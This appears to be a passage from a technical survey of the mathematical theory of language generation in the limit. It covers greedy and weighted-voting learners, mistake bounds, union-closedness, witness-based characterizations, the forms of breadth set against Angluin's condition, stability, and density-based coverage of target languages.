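2. It goes through the candidates L₁ to Lₜ in order, ignoring inconsistent ones. If I ∩ Lᵢ is infinite, it replaces I with I ∩ Lᵢ. Otherwise it skips Lᵢ.
3. It outputs an unseen string from I.

Let m(Lᵢ) be the size of the largest finite set obtained by intersecting Lᵢ with any of the candidates before it, or 0 if there is none. Charikar and Pabbaraju prove that if Lᵢ is the target, the learner makes no errors once it has seen max(i, m(Lᵢ) + 1) distinct examples. By then the learner considers Lᵢ. When it reaches Lᵢ, the set I ∩ Lᵢ contains all the examples, so it has more than m(Lᵢ) members. Since it is also an intersection of Lᵢ with earlier candidates, it must be infinite by the definition of m(Lᵢ). The learner therefore does not skip Lᵢ, and I lies inside the target from that point on.

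With the even numbers and the multiples of 3, this learner considers both languages from step 2 on and outputs multiples of 6.

The greedy bound depends on the order of the list. For "even numbers plus 1, 3, 5" and "odd numbers", the bound is 1 example for whichever language is listed first and 4 for the other. No learner can succeed with fewer than 4 examples on both, because any output after 1, 3 and 5 is wrong for one of them. In *Pareto-optimal Non-uniform Language Generation* (2025), Charikar and Pabbaraju therefore look for Pareto-optimal times, meaning that any algorithm that is faster on one language must be slower on another. Both orders of the two-language list meet this standard. A learner that always waits for four examples does not, because it could speed up on one language without slowing down on the other.

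The greedy algorithm can also fail to meet the standard. Suppose the listed languages are, in order, all positive integers and the multiples of 3, 2, 4 and 8. At step 1 the greedy algorithm considers only the first language and may output 1, which is wrong for the other four. A learner that outputs only multiples of 24 is right from the first example for every target, because all five languages contain them.

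### What membership queries cannot provide

The greedy learner must determine whether an intersection is infinite, which finitely many membership queries cannot settle. Charikar and Pabbaraju show that no deterministic algorithm using only membership queries can generate non-uniformly from every collection of two languages.

In their proof, the adversary makes up the two languages, L₀ and L₁, while the learner plays. It puts every string it shows into both languages. Whenever the learner asks about or outputs a new string, the adversary puts that string into only one of the two, alternating between them. The examples are therefore always consistent with both languages, and the only strings the learner finds in both are ones it has already seen.

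If the learner keeps asking forever at some step, it never produces an output and so fails. Otherwise it outputs a string at every step, and each string is missing from L₀ or L₁. Suppose that for each language there were a finite number of examples after which the learner made no more errors. The adversary waits until the number of examples exceeds both bounds, looks at the next output, and chooses as the target a language that lacks that string. All the examples so far belong to that language, so the adversary can still enumerate it in full, and the learner has made an error after its bound.

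This does not contradict Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result for finite collections, which also uses only membership queries, because their learner is told in advance whether all the candidates share infinitely many strings and, if not, the value of d. If the two languages share exactly three strings, a learner with this information waits for a fourth example, which identifies the target. If they share infinitely many, it can search for an unseen common string and be certain to find one. Without that information, the learner cannot determine whether the search will end.

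### How large the bounds become

A finite bound can still be too large to be useful. Arenas and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation*, study how many examples uniform generation requires for finite families taken from standard language classes. The formula d + 1 shows how fast that number can grow.

Let L₁ contain every string of a's and b's that begins with a, plus every string of length at most 30. Let L₂ be the same, but with b as the first letter instead of a. A finite automaton with 33 states can recognize either language. The two languages share only the 2³¹ − 1 strings of length at most 30, so a learner may need 2,147,483,648 distinct examples before its output is certain to be valid. Each additional state in the automata roughly doubles this number.

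For context-free languages, no computable formula bounds the number of examples a learner needs. One can write a computer's run on a fixed input as a string that lists its successive states, with every second state reversed. One context-free grammar can check the odd-numbered steps, and another can check the even-numbered ones. The strings that satisfy both grammars are the correct records of the first k steps, one for each k. If the computation halts after s steps, the two languages share s + 1 strings, and the learner needs s + 2 examples. A computable bound on the number of examples would therefore also bound the running time of every computation that halts. One could then tell whether any computation halts by running it for that long, but Turing proved that no general method for this exists.

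### Counting errors instead of examples

In the example with the two automata, a learner may have to wait for more than two billion examples, but it need not make more than one error. It can output strings of length at most 30 until the adversary has shown all of them, guess once, and learn from the next new example which language is the target. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, study the total number of invalid outputs. They ignore steps where the adversary repeats an example. They also let the learner move before each example instead of after it, which changes the counts by at most one.

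For a finite collection of N languages, a learner that uses weighted voting makes at most log₂ N errors, rounded down. Each candidate language starts with weight 1. At every step, the learner outputs the unseen string for which the candidates containing it have the greatest total weight. When the next example arrives, the learner sets the weight of every candidate that does not contain the example to 0, then doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that did not contain its output.

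The total weight never increases. The learner could have output the string the adversary showed next, so the supporters of that string weighed no more than the supporters of the learner's output. The supporters that drop out therefore weigh at least as much as the doubling adds. The total starts at N, and each error doubles the target's weight, so k errors imply 2ᵏ ≤ N. With 1,024 candidates, the learner makes at most ten errors, however large the closure dimension is.

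The same learner also stops making errors after d + 1 distinct examples, the fewest possible. By then, the closure contains an unseen string. Every candidate with positive weight supports that string, so the learner outputs it or another unseen string that they all support.

The logarithm is the best bound that depends only on the number of languages. Kleinberg and colleagues construct collections in which the candidates are the leaves of a binary tree. Each example reveals whether the target lies in the left or the right half of the remaining candidates. The learner's output can belong to languages in only one half, so the adversary puts the target in the other half and makes the output wrong.

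When the list of candidate languages is infinite, they cannot all start with weight 1, because the total weight would be infinite. The learner instead gives the i-th language an initial weight of 1/i² and considers the first 2ᵗ candidates at step t. If the target is Lᵢ, the learner makes at most 3 log₂ i + log₂(π²/6) errors. For the thousandth language, this is at most 30 errors, and doubling the position adds at most three to the bound.

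But here the learner has to choose between making few errors and making its last error early. The greedy algorithm guarantees a waiting time within a constant factor of max(i, m(Lᵢ)). Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for some lists, any learner with such a guarantee must make a number of errors that grows in proportion to i. In their example, the strings form infinitely many rows. For some large n, the language Lₖ contains all of row k and the first nʲ strings of every earlier row j. The adversary shows the first n strings of row 1, then the first n² strings of row 2, and so on.

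When the adversary has finished its part of row k, all the examples fit Lₖ and every later language. If the learner's next output is outside Lₖ, the adversary makes Lₖ the target. This error comes very late, since m(Lₖ) is only about 1/n of the number of examples shown. To keep its waiting time short, the learner has to output an unseen member of Lₖ. At this point, every such string is further along row k, and no later language contains it. If the target is L₁₀₀, the learner therefore makes one error for nearly every earlier language. A modified greedy algorithm achieves the short waiting time with at most 2(i − 1) errors.

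### Random examples

All these bounds assume an adversary who presents the examples in the worst order. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas instead draw the examples independently from a probability distribution on the target language. They study learning curves, which show how fast the chance of an error falls as the number of examples n grows while the target and the distribution stay fixed.

When only validity is required, non-uniform generation implies that the curve falls exponentially. Suppose a learner makes no errors on K after t distinct examples. Choose any t strings that have positive probability, and let p be the probability of the least likely one. The chance that n draws miss a particular string is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of the t strings is still missing is at most t(1 − p)ⁿ. With t = 4 and p = 0.05, for example, the chance of an error after 200 draws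 is at most about 1 in 7,000.

In general the curve cannot fall faster than exponentially. If two candidates share exactly one string and all n draws produce it, the learner has to guess, and the probability of this falls only exponentially in n. The exponential curve also does not give a single sample size that works for every target and distribution, because t and p depend on both, and t may be as large as in the automata example.

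### When two solvable collections form an unsolvable one

Every countable collection is generatable, meaning that a single learner can generate in the limit from all its languages. Some uncountable collections, which are too large to put in a numbered list, are not. One example is the collection of all infinite sets of positive integers. The adversary starts with 1 and then always shows a number larger than any that it has shown or the learner has output. Each of the learner's outputs is then either a repeat of an example or a number that the adversary skips, so the learner is wrong at every step. *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner that makes random choices also fails.

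Their main result is that two generatable collections can have a union that is not generatable. In the example, one collection consists of every language that contains all the negative integers, with or without positive ones. A learner can generate from it by outputting unseen negative integers. The other consists of every language that contains all the positive integers, with or without negative ones, and a learner can generate from it by outputting unseen positive integers.

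The union of these two families is still generatable. The learner checks how far the examples run without a gap through 1, 2, 3, … and through −1, −2, −3, …, and outputs an unseen number on the side with the longer run. For instance, if the target contains every negative integer but not 6, the positive run never gets past 5, while the negative run grows without limit. If the target contains all the integers except 0, an unseen number from either side is correct.

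Hanneke and colleagues defeat this strategy by replacing the mirror image with a different family, which can be called the positive family. It contains the set of all positive integers and, for every i, each language that consists of −1, −2, …, −i and all but finitely many positive integers. This family is countable, and it is easy to generate from on its own because a learner that works its way up through the positive integers eventually passes all the missing ones. But a target in the positive family may lack the number 1, and then the positive run never begins.

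No other strategy works for the union of the negative and positive families, because the adversary can play as follows.

1. It shows 1, 2, 3, … until the learner outputs an unseen positive integer p above all those shown. If the learner never does so, the target is the set of positive integers, and the learner has never produced an unseen member of it.
2. It shows −1, −2, −3, … until the learner outputs an unseen negative integer. If the learner never does so, the target consists of the negative integers and the few positive ones shown so far. It belongs to the negative family, and again the learner has been wrong at every step since the switch.
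3. It returns to the positive integers, starting above every number that it has shown or the learner has output. It thereby skips p for good. It continues upwards until the learner again outputs a new, larger positive integer, then resumes the negative integers where it left off, and so on.

If the learner never responds in some later round of positive integers, the target is in the positive family, because the adversary has shown finitely many negative integers and skipped only finitely many positive ones. If the learner always responds, the adversary eventually shows every negative integer, so the target is in the negative family. This target excludes every p at which the adversary switched, so the learner has made infinitely many errors.

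The negative family allows uniform generation and the positive family allows non-uniform generation, but their union is not generatable, so no general method can combine two working generators into one that covers both collections. This is close to the simplest way a union can fail, because the union of two countable collections is countable and therefore generatable, and Li, Raman and Tewari proved that any finite union of collections with finite closure dimension is also generatable. Hanneke and colleagues contrast this with classification, where the union of two learnable classes is always learnable.

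### An exact condition for generation in the limit

Li, Raman and Tewari left open which uncountable collections are generatable. Li, Han and colleagues answer this in a September 2026 preprint, *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit*. They assign each language a finite subset of its strings, called its witness. A language is active if the examples include its whole witness and it contains every example. A collection is generatable if and only if witnesses can be chosen so that, whenever a finite set of examples makes at least one language active, infinitely many strings belong to every active language.

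Such witnesses are sufficient. The target's witness is finite, so the adversary eventually shows all of it, and from then on the target is active. The learner outputs an unseen string that all active languages share, which therefore belongs to the target. Unlike the tell-tales in Angluin's condition, a witness does not have to rule out smaller languages, so several languages can stay active forever as long as they share enough strings.

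The converse is harder to prove because a learner's output may depend on the order of the examples. The proof turns any successful learner into one whose output depends only on the set of examples. The new learner simulates the old one on sequences of those examples and extends them step by step, looking for outputs that have not yet appeared as examples. These outputs may be errors or valid strings that the adversary has yet to show. An endless chain of ever longer sequences with true errors could serve as an enumeration on which the old learner never stops making errors. This would contradict the old learner's success, so any such chain ends, and for each target L there is a finite set T(L) that takes the simulation past the chain's end. The new learner is right on every finite set of examples from L that includes T(L).

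These sets satisfy the condition. Suppose that for some examples the active languages shared only a finite set C. This set contains the examples, and therefore the witness of every active language, so after seeing exactly the strings in C, the new learner must output an unseen string that belongs to every active language. No such string exists, because the learner has already seen all the strings these languages share.

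For a countable list, one can build the witnesses directly. The witness of Lᵢ includes, for each earlier candidate Lⱼ that does not contain all of Lᵢ, a string of Lᵢ that Lⱼ lacks. One then adds more strings until the witness has at least i members, so that only finitely many candidates can be active at a time. The last active candidate, like the last critical language, is a subset of all the others, so the intersection of the active candidates is that whole language.

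The condition also accounts for the union of the negative family and its mirror image. If a target contains all the negative integers and the smallest positive integer it lacks is r, let its witness be −1, …, −r. If it contains all the positive integers and the first negative integer it lacks is −s, let its witness be 1, …, s. If two such languages were both active, the second would contain −1, …, −r, so r would be less than s, and the first would contain 1, …, s, so s would be less than r. This is a contradiction, so they are never active together, which is also why comparing the two runs works. Li, Han and colleagues prove that no fixed limit on witness size works for this collection, whereas every countable collection has one-string witnesses.

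The theorem implies that the union of the negative and positive families has no suitable witnesses. But it gives no method for finding witnesses or showing that none exist, so showing this for the union still relies on Hanneke and colleagues' adversary. The theorem also gives no bound on the number of examples, because an adversary can withhold even a one-string witness for an arbitrarily long time.

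Li, Han and colleagues also prove that no measure similar to the closure dimension can settle the question. Such a measure is infinite for a collection only if it is already infinite for some countable part of it, and every countable part is generatable even when the whole collection is not. Knowing the closure of every finite set of examples is not enough either. In both the collection of sets that lack only finitely many positive integers and the collection of all infinite sets of positive integers, the closure of any finite set of examples is that set itself. The first collection is generatable because it is countable, but the second is not generatable.

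The authors used OpenAI's Codex to help develop the proofs, and they checked the characterization and the results on witness sizes in the proof assistant Lean. Their results on computability have only written proofs. One of these results concerns a collection with a single language, an infinite set of integers with no infinite subset that a program can list. Here the empty set is a suitable witness, and a function that always outputs an unseen member exists, but no program can generate from the language without membership queries.

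## Why covering the whole language brings back the difficulty of identification

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm eventually stops making errors, but it may then produce less and less of the target language. They left open whether a better algorithm could avoid this loss. The strictest form of breadth requires the learner to be able to produce every string of the target and nothing else, which is possible only on collections where the learner could also identify the target. Allowing the learner to miss finitely many strings helps on some collections, but not on the arithmetic progressions.

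### Four forms of breadth

One string per step is not enough to judge breadth, so the learner now has an output set G at each step. Charikar and Pabbaraju describe G as all the strings the learner would generate if the examples stopped at step t and it continued from what it had learned so far. G may include strings that the adversary has already shown, and allowing them does not affect the results on exact breadth.

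Kalavasis and colleagues introduced three definitions of breadth, and Charikar and Pabbaraju added exhaustive generation. All four require a condition to hold at every step from some finite step on.

| Form of breadth | Condition on the output set G when the target is K |
|---|---|
| Exact breadth | G equals K |
| Approximate breadth | G lies inside K and misses only finitely many of its strings |
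| Unambiguous generation | G differs from K in fewer strings than from any other candidate |
| Exhaustive generation | G contains only finitely many strings outside K, and every string of K is in G, among the examples or among the learner's earlier outputs |

Exact breadth is the strongest, since a learner whose output set equals K also meets the other three conditions.

Unambiguous generation requires the output set G to differ from the target in fewer strings than it differs from any other candidate, counting both the invalid strings in G and the valid strings missing from it. Suppose the only candidates are the even and the odd positive integers, and the target is the even ones. The output set 1, 4, 6, 8, … contains the invalid number 1 and misses the valid number 2. It is still unambiguous, because it differs from the even numbers in two places and from the odd numbers in infinitely many.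 The comparison with other candidates excludes a learner that generates from the wrong language forever. Suppose instead that the target is all the positive integers and another candidate lacks only 5. If a learner always generates from that other candidate, its output set has approximate breadth because it misses only 5, but it is not unambiguous because it matches the other candidate exactly.

Approximate breadth and exhaustive generation also allow different errors. An exhaustive generator may keep a few invalid strings in its output set, which approximate breadth forbids. But it may leave a valid string out of G only if that string has already appeared as an example or an output.

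### Where missing a few strings makes the task easier

The earlier collection contains the set of all positive integers and, for every i, that set with i removed. A learner can achieve approximate breadth on this collection without looking at the examples. At step t, it produces t, and its output set is t, t + 1, t + 2, …. If the target lacks 7, the output set is valid from step 8 on and misses only numbers below t that the learner has already produced, so the learner also generates exhaustively. Charikar and Pabbaraju gave this example with all the integers instead of just the positive ones.

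Exact breadth is harder because the output set must equal the target, so anyone who knew the output set would know which number, if any, was missing. But the collection is not identifiable. The set of all positive integers has no tell-tale, because for any finite set T of positive integers, removing a number outside T leaves a smaller candidate that still contains T.

### Turning a generator into an identifier

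In their first paper on breadth, Kalavasis and colleagues prove this link between exact breadth and identification. They assume that one can decide, for any string, whether the generator can output it. Under this assumption, a valid generator with exact breadth yields an identifier.

Under exact breadth, any string that the generator cannot produce lies outside K, so the generator gives an identifier the negative examples that the adversary withholds. The strings that the generator can produce do not help by themselves, because they are members of K and the adversary already supplies those.

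Let u₁, u₂, u₃, … be a list of all strings. At step t, the identifier does the following:

1. It gives the examples Sₜ to the generating algorithm and obtains a generator with output set G.
2. It decides for each of the strings u₁ to uₜ whether it belongs to G.
3. It guesses the first candidate among L₁ to Lₜ that contains exactly those of the t strings that belong to G. If there is none, it guesses L₁.

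From some step on, G equals K. The identifier then follows the rule for identification from labelled strings, with the generator supplying the labels, so it eventually names K and never changes its guess.

If the target is P(−3, 1), the set of integers from −3 up, the identifier drops Q(0, 1), the set of all integers, because −4 is not in the output set.

The argument requires exact breadth, meaning that the generator's output set contains every valid string and no invalid ones. If the generator could miss valid strings, the absence of −4 from its output set would not prove that −4 is invalid. If it could include invalid strings, the identifier could mistake them for valid ones. A generator that only has to produce valid strings can leave others out, so its output set does not let the identifier determine the target language in this way. This is why generation can succeed on every countable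 collection while identification fails on many.

### Which generators this argument covers

For some programs that generate strings at random, no program can decide whether a given string is a possible output. For example, a generator could pick a program and a number s at random, run the program for s steps, and output the program's text if it has stopped by then. This generator can output exactly the programs that eventually stop, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs those are.

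Generators that build text token by token do not have this problem. To find out whether such a generator can produce "the cat sat", one checks whether it can begin with "the", continue "the" with "cat", continue "the cat" with "sat", and then stop. Each check covers one step of generation, which is a finite computation, so the procedure always ends. A step may make random choices or call another system, such as a code interpreter, as long as it finishes. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that this class includes large language models. The proof does not depend on how the model computes the next token or how it was trained.

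The result also applies to Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm, which outputs one string per step. Its output set at each step contains only that string, which one can compute by running the algorithm.

### An argument that covers every generator

The reduction did not rule out that a generator with an undecidable output set could have exact breadth on a non-identifiable collection. Charikar and Pabbaraju found a collection on which no generator of any kind can even generate exhaustively. They and, independently, Kalavasis and colleagues then proved general results without assuming decidability.

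The general proof runs the adversary from the identification proof directly against the generator, without building an identifier. Let L be a candidate that has no tell-tale. In each stage, the adversary enumerates a smaller candidate inside L that contains every string shown so far, until the generator's output set equals that candidate. It then shows a string of L that is not in the smaller candidate, along with the first string of L in some fixed order that it has not yet shown.

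If some stage never ends, the smaller candidate is the target, and the generator never has exact breadth for it during that stage. If every stage ends, the adversary eventually shows all of L, so L is the target. But at the end of each stage, the generator's output set is a language smaller than L, so the generator lacks exact breadth for L infinitely often.

When each candidate language is the set of positive integers with at most one number removed, the adversary always skips one number and goes back for it later. The table shows a possible run, with made-up stage lengths.

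| Stage | New numbers shown | Skipped number | Output set that ends the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | all except 1 |
| 2 | 1, 7, 8 | 6 | all except 6 |
| 3 | 6, 10 | 9 | all except 9 |
| 4 | 9, 12, 13, 14 | 11 | all except 11 |

If the learner keeps 6 in its output set during stage 2, the adversary never shows 6. The target is then the set without 6, and the learner's output set contains an invalid number forever. A learner that removes 6 is missing a valid number as soon as the adversary turns back to show it. The proof works whether or not a program can decide what is in the output set, because the examples determine the set and the adversary does not need to compute anything about it.

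If every candidate has a tell-tale, the learner can identify the target and use that language as its output set. A countable collection therefore allows exact breadth if and only if it satisfies Angluin's condition.

The equivalence does not take computability into account. Charikar and Pabbaraju distinguish between the existence of tell-tales and a procedure that lists them. Exact breadth requires that tell-tales exist, and a procedure that lists them is sufficient. Their existence alone is also sufficient if the learner can determine whether one candidate language is contained in another, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm then generates with exact breadth when its current language is used as the output set.

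The proof uses only the fact that no output set can have exact breadth for two different languages. Kalavasis and colleagues call this property uniqueness. Unambiguous generation has it too, since a set cannot be closer to K than to L and also closer to L than to K. So unambiguous generation also requires Angluin's condition, even though it allows both invalid and missing strings.

The same reasoning applies to goals that are not defined in terms of breadth. Suppose the generator only has to score strictly better on the target language than on every other candidate, for instance on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. No output can score strictly best on two languages at once, so this goal is also unattainable in general for a collection that violates Angluin's condition.

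### The weak form of Angluin's condition

A single output set can have approximate breadth for two different languages. For example, the set 10, 11, 12, … has approximate breadth both for the positive integers and for the positive integers without 6. The adversary therefore cannot force the learner to fail by switching between these two languages.

Approximate breadth can still bring back the difficulty of identification when two languages differ in infinitely many strings. An output set with approximate breadth differs from its target in only finitely many strings, so the same set cannot work for both languages. Kalavasis and colleagues and Charikar and Pabbaraju therefore use a weaker form of Angluin's condition. It requires every language L in the collection to have a finite subset T such that any language in the collection that contains T and is a proper subset of L misses only finitely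 many strings of L.

The collection of sets formed by removing at most one number from the positive integers satisfies the weak form. T can even be empty, because any two sets in the collection differ in at most two numbers. The collection made up of Q(0, 1), the set of all integers, and the ray P(a, 1) for every integer a does not satisfy the weak form. Any finite set of integers lies inside some ray, and every ray misses infinitely many negative integers.

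Charikar and Pabbaraju used this collection to show that exhaustive generation can be impossible. Their adversary extends the examples downwards in stages, as in the identification proof, but ends each stage once the output set contains only finitely many numbers below the current ray. If a stage never ends, the target is a ray and the output set always contains infinitely many invalid numbers. If every stage ends, the target is the set of all integers, and at the end of each stage the output set misses infinitely many of them. The examples and the learner's earlier outputs are finite in number, so they cannot include all the missing integers.

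A learner that makes random choices also fails, even though Charikar and Pabbaraju require it to meet the conditions only with probability above one half at each step from some point on. At the end of a late enough stage, two events would each have probability above one half: the output set contains only finitely many numbers below the current ray, and the output set, the examples and the earlier outputs together cover all the integers. These events cannot occur together, so they cannot both have probability above one half.

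Approximate breadth and exhaustive generation are each possible exactly when a countable collection satisfies the weak form, and neither result needs the decidability assumption. The gain over exact breadth is modest, since the regular languages and the arithmetic progressions both violate even the weak form. The regular languages violate it because they include all the rays when the integers are written in binary. Unambiguous generation also allows only finitely many mistakes in the output set, but it requires the full condition because the output set must single out one candidate, while a set with approximate breadth may suit several.

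Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm achieves approximate breadth when the weak form of Angluin's condition holds, provided it compares whole languages and takes the last critical language as its output set. Eventually the target K is critical and the examples include its set T. The last critical language then lies inside K and contains all the examples, including T, so by the weak form it misses only finitely many strings of K. The learner does not need to know T, or even whether the collection satisfies either condition. If Angluin's condition holds, the same algorithm achieves exact breadth, and if neither condition holds, its output set is still eventually valid and infinite.

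Kalavasis and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs only membership queries and a procedure that lists the elements of a set T for each candidate. At step t, the algorithm chooses the first candidate that contains all the examples and for which every element of T listed within t steps is among the examples. This choice eventually settles on K or on an earlier candidate that contains K and has only finitely many extra strings. The algorithm then removes the first t strings in the list of all strings from its output set. Once t is large enough, this removes every extra string, along with only finitely many valid ones. In the earlier example, if the set of all positive integers comes first on the list and its T is empty, the output set at step t is t + 1, t + 2, …, which is almost the same as that of the learner that ignores its examples.

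For exhaustive generation, Charikar and Pabbaraju start from the last critical language and go back up the chain, adding every critical language that exceeds the last one by only finitely many strings. Eventually K is among these languages, so the result covers all of K. It may also contain invalid strings from languages larger than K, but only finitely many. For this, the learner must determine whether the difference between two candidates is finite, which it cannot do in general with membership queries alone.

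A learner with approximate breadth may still produce strings that cover little of the target. In Cai and colleagues' powers-of-two example, the learner has approximate breadth throughout because its output set lacks only finitely many numbers at every step. At step 10, for instance, the set lacks only the 1,013 numbers from 11 to 1,023. Yet the learner produces only 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Approximate breadth describes what the learner could produce if it stopped learning, and the number of missing strings may grow without limit as long as it is finite at each step.

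The definition also does not distinguish small omissions from large ones. An output set that misses every billionth string of K fails it, as does one that contains only every billionth string.

### Random examples do not help

Kalavasis and colleagues also study identification and breadth when examples are drawn at random instead of chosen by an adversary. In classification, this change can make an impossible task possible. For instance, a learner may have to say on which side of an unknown threshold points on the real line lie. No learner can limit its errors when an adversary chooses the points, but the threshold is easy to learn from random points.

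Random examples make no such difference to identification. If a collection is identifiable in the limit, the probability of a wrong guess can fall almost exponentially in the number of examples. If the collection is not identifiable, then for every learner there is a distribution over the strings of some candidate language for which the probability of a wrong guess does not tend to zero.

The proof of the negative half starts from a result by Angluin, which Kalavasis and colleagues strengthen. They show that if a collection is not identifiable, then for any learner there is a distribution on which it makes infinitely many wrong guesses with probability at least one third. The chance of an error at step n could still tend to zero, with errors becoming rarer but never stopping, so the proof must rule this out. If the error probability did tend to zero, one could split the examples into batches,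 run the learner on each and take a majority vote. The error probability would then fall so fast that its sum over all steps would be finite. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability, the majority-vote learner would make only finitely many errors with probability 1, which contradicts the strengthened result.

A generator with exact breadth and a decidable output set would again provide an identifier, so it cannot succeed on such a collection with random examples either. In their later paper, Kalavasis and colleagues sketch how to remove the decidability assumption here too. The vote now has to combine generators instead of guesses. This would be difficult for generators that are merely valid, because they may all be right and still never produce the same string. But generators with exact breadth can all produce the same strings of K. If most of the batches yield such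 generators, one can sample from all the generators repeatedly until a large enough share, say more than two thirds, produce the same string, and output that string.

As in the adversarial game, exact breadth is therefore achievable exactly when the collection is identifiable. A learner can then make the probability of falling short of exact breadth decrease exponentially, whereas on any other collection no learner can make it tend to zero for every distribution. The same holds for approximate breadth, with the weak form of Angluin's condition in place of identifiability.

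### When the output set must stop changing

A learner is stable if its output set eventually stops changing. Kalavasis and colleagues compare this to training a model for a while and then leaving it unchanged. A learner with exact breadth is always stable, because its output set equals K from some step on. A learner with approximate breadth may not be, and the one that outputs t, t + 1, t + 2, … changes its set at every step.

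Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a stable learner, which lacks this freedom to keep changing, can achieve approximate breadth only on collections that satisfy Angluin's full condition, where exact breadth is also possible. Their first paper proved this for generators with decidable output sets, and their later proof covers all generators.

The earlier adversary argument needs a new idea here, because we cannot tell at any given step whether a learner has stopped changing. Let L again be a candidate without a tell-tale. The adversary plays in stages as before, but ends each stage as soon as the output set has approximate breadth for that stage's smaller candidate. If every stage ends, L is the target.

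Suppose the learner's output set eventually settles on a set G that lies inside L and misses s of its strings. At the end of every later stage, G also lies inside that stage's smaller candidate, so the candidate consists of G and some of the s missing strings. This leaves at most 2ˢ possible candidates. The adversary never reuses a candidate, because before moving to a new one it shows a string that the previous one lacks. After at most 2ˢ further stages, the possibilities run out and the output set has to change, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled.

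The count is even smaller when the candidates are the positive integers with at most one number removed. If G misses only 6, 9 and 11, the only candidates with a number removed that contain G are the three that leave out 6, 9 or 11, and the adversary has used all of them after three stages.

For exhaustive generation, the effect of stability depends on whether invalid strings are allowed. Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem lists stable exhaustive generation among the tasks that need the full condition, but this is correct only if no invalid strings are allowed. If finitely many are allowed, a learner that always outputs all the positive integers is stable and exhaustive on the collection just described, even though that collection violates the full condition. If the target lacks only 6, for example, the output set covers the target and contains one invalid number. A summary table in the same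 paper accordingly gives the weak form as the condition for stable learners that cover the whole target but output finitely many invalid strings.

| Form of breadth | Condition if the output set may keep changing | Condition if it must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Exact breadth | Angluin's condition | Angluin's condition |
| Unambiguous generation | Angluin's condition | Angluin's condition |
| Approximate breadth | weak form | Angluin's condition |
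| Exhaustive generation without invalid strings | weak form | Angluin's condition |
| Exhaustive generation with finitely many invalid strings | weak form | weak form |

Stability can be a problem even for a learner that doesn't attempt breadth. Velegkas proved that no stable learner with an infinite output set can be eventually valid on the collection of languages formed by removing at most one number from the positive integers, although an unstable learner can miss only finitely many strings there. On the collection consisting of the integers and their rays, a learner can be stable and always valid by outputting all the integers from the first example up and never changing this set. However, no learner, stable or unstable, can achieve approximate breadth on that collection.

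If a collection has finite closure dimension, a learner can reach a stable and valid infinite output set. As soon as the closure is certain to be infinite, the learner can compute it once and keep it. The rays have closure dimension 0, so they meet this condition. Kalavasis and colleagues did not find a condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

They also consider a different remedy for an output set that keeps narrowing. From some step on, the set must be valid and never shrink, and it must keep growing from time to time unless it equals K. A learner with approximate breadth misses only finitely many strings, so under this requirement it eventually adds them all and reaches exact breadth. It therefore needs Angluin's condition. Without approximate breadth, the requirement is easier to meet. On the rays, the learner can output all the integers from the smallest example up, and this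 set grows whenever a smaller example appears. If the target is the set of all integers, the output set eventually includes any given integer, but at every step it misses infinitely many others.

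## How much of a language can be covered, with and without errors

Approximate breadth does not allow a learner to omit infinitely many strings, even if they make up only a small share of the target. Kleinberg and Wei instead measure the share of the target that the learner covers. By this measure, a learner can stop making errors and still cover half of the target for every countable collection, including those for which exact breadth is impossible.

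### Upper and lower density

Suppose the strings of the target K come in a fixed order k₁, k₂, k₃, …, and let O be a set of outputs. For each N, one can compute the share of the first N strings of K that belong to O. The lower density of O in K is the lower limit of this share as N grows, and the upper density is its upper limit:

- lower density = lim inf |O ∩ {k₁, …, k_N}| / N
- upper density = lim sup |O ∩ {k₁, …, k_N}| / N

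Upper and lower density can differ. Let K be the positive integers, and let O contain the blocks 1 to 2, 3 to 6, 9 to 18 and so on, with each block running from 3ᵏ to 2 · 3ᵏ. The share of the first N integers that O contains peaks at the end of each block and is lowest just before the next one. O contains 1,100 of the first 1,458 integers, or about 75%. The next block begins at 2,187, so O contains the same 1,100 of the first 2,186, or about 50%. This pattern repeats with every block, giving an upper density of 3/4 and a lower density of 1/2. Lower density is the more demanding measure because it limits how far the share can fall at any large N.

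Density also depends on the order in which the strings are listed. The even numbers have density 1/2 among the positive integers in their usual order. But we can also list the integers as 2, 1, 4, 6, 3, 8, 10, 12, 14, 5, …, with one odd number after the first even number, the next after two more even numbers, the next after four more, and so on. Every positive integer still appears, but the odd numbers become so rare that the even numbers have density 1.

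Kleinberg and Wei interpret the order as a ranking by importance and require all candidates to share it. Without a shared order, two candidates could contain almost the same strings in very different orders. The same outputs could then have high density in one and low density in the other, and the learner might be unable to tell which candidate was the target.

### Coverage at one step and over a whole run

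The definitions of breadth use the set of strings the learner could output at a single step. One can also consider the set of all strings the learner outputs over the whole run. This second set can be dense even if the learner keeps returning to very sparse candidates.

Kleinberg and Wei illustrate this with a collection that contains the set of all positive integers and, for every k, the language Lₖ, consisting of the numbers from 1 to k and all multiples of 100. Suppose the learner names a candidate at each step and must eventually name only candidates inside the target. The adversary shows 1 and then multiples of 100 until the learner names L₁, the only candidate inside L₁. It then shows 2 and more multiples of 100 until the learner names L₁ or L₂, and continues in this way. If this goes on forever, the target is the set of all positive integers, and the learner has infinitely often named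 a candidate with density 0.01.

If the earlier collection uses multiples of 2ⁱ instead of multiples of 100, the adversary can force any learner that names candidates to name ones whose densities tend to zero.

A learner that only has to output strings can do much better. In the collection with multiples of 100, it can follow this rule:

- If the new example is not a multiple of 100, output the smallest positive integer that neither side has used.
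- Otherwise, or if the adversary repeats an example, output an unused multiple of 100.

The first part of the rule can cause errors, because the examples do not guarantee that the smallest unused integer belongs to the target. But if the target is Lₖ, the adversary can show at most k numbers that are not multiples of 100, so the learner uses this part at most k times and makes only finitely many errors.

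If the target is the set of all positive integers, the learner covers at least 49.5% of it. Let n be a number, not a multiple of 100, that the adversary shows before the learner has output it. When the learner last took a risk, it chose the smallest unused number, and n was still unused, so that output was smaller than n. Each such n corresponds to a different output, except the first, which has no earlier risk to match. Up to any N, the learner therefore has at least as many outputs as there are such n, minus one. The outputs and these n together include all the integers that are not multiples of 100, which make up 99% of the target, so the learner covers at least half of that 99%.

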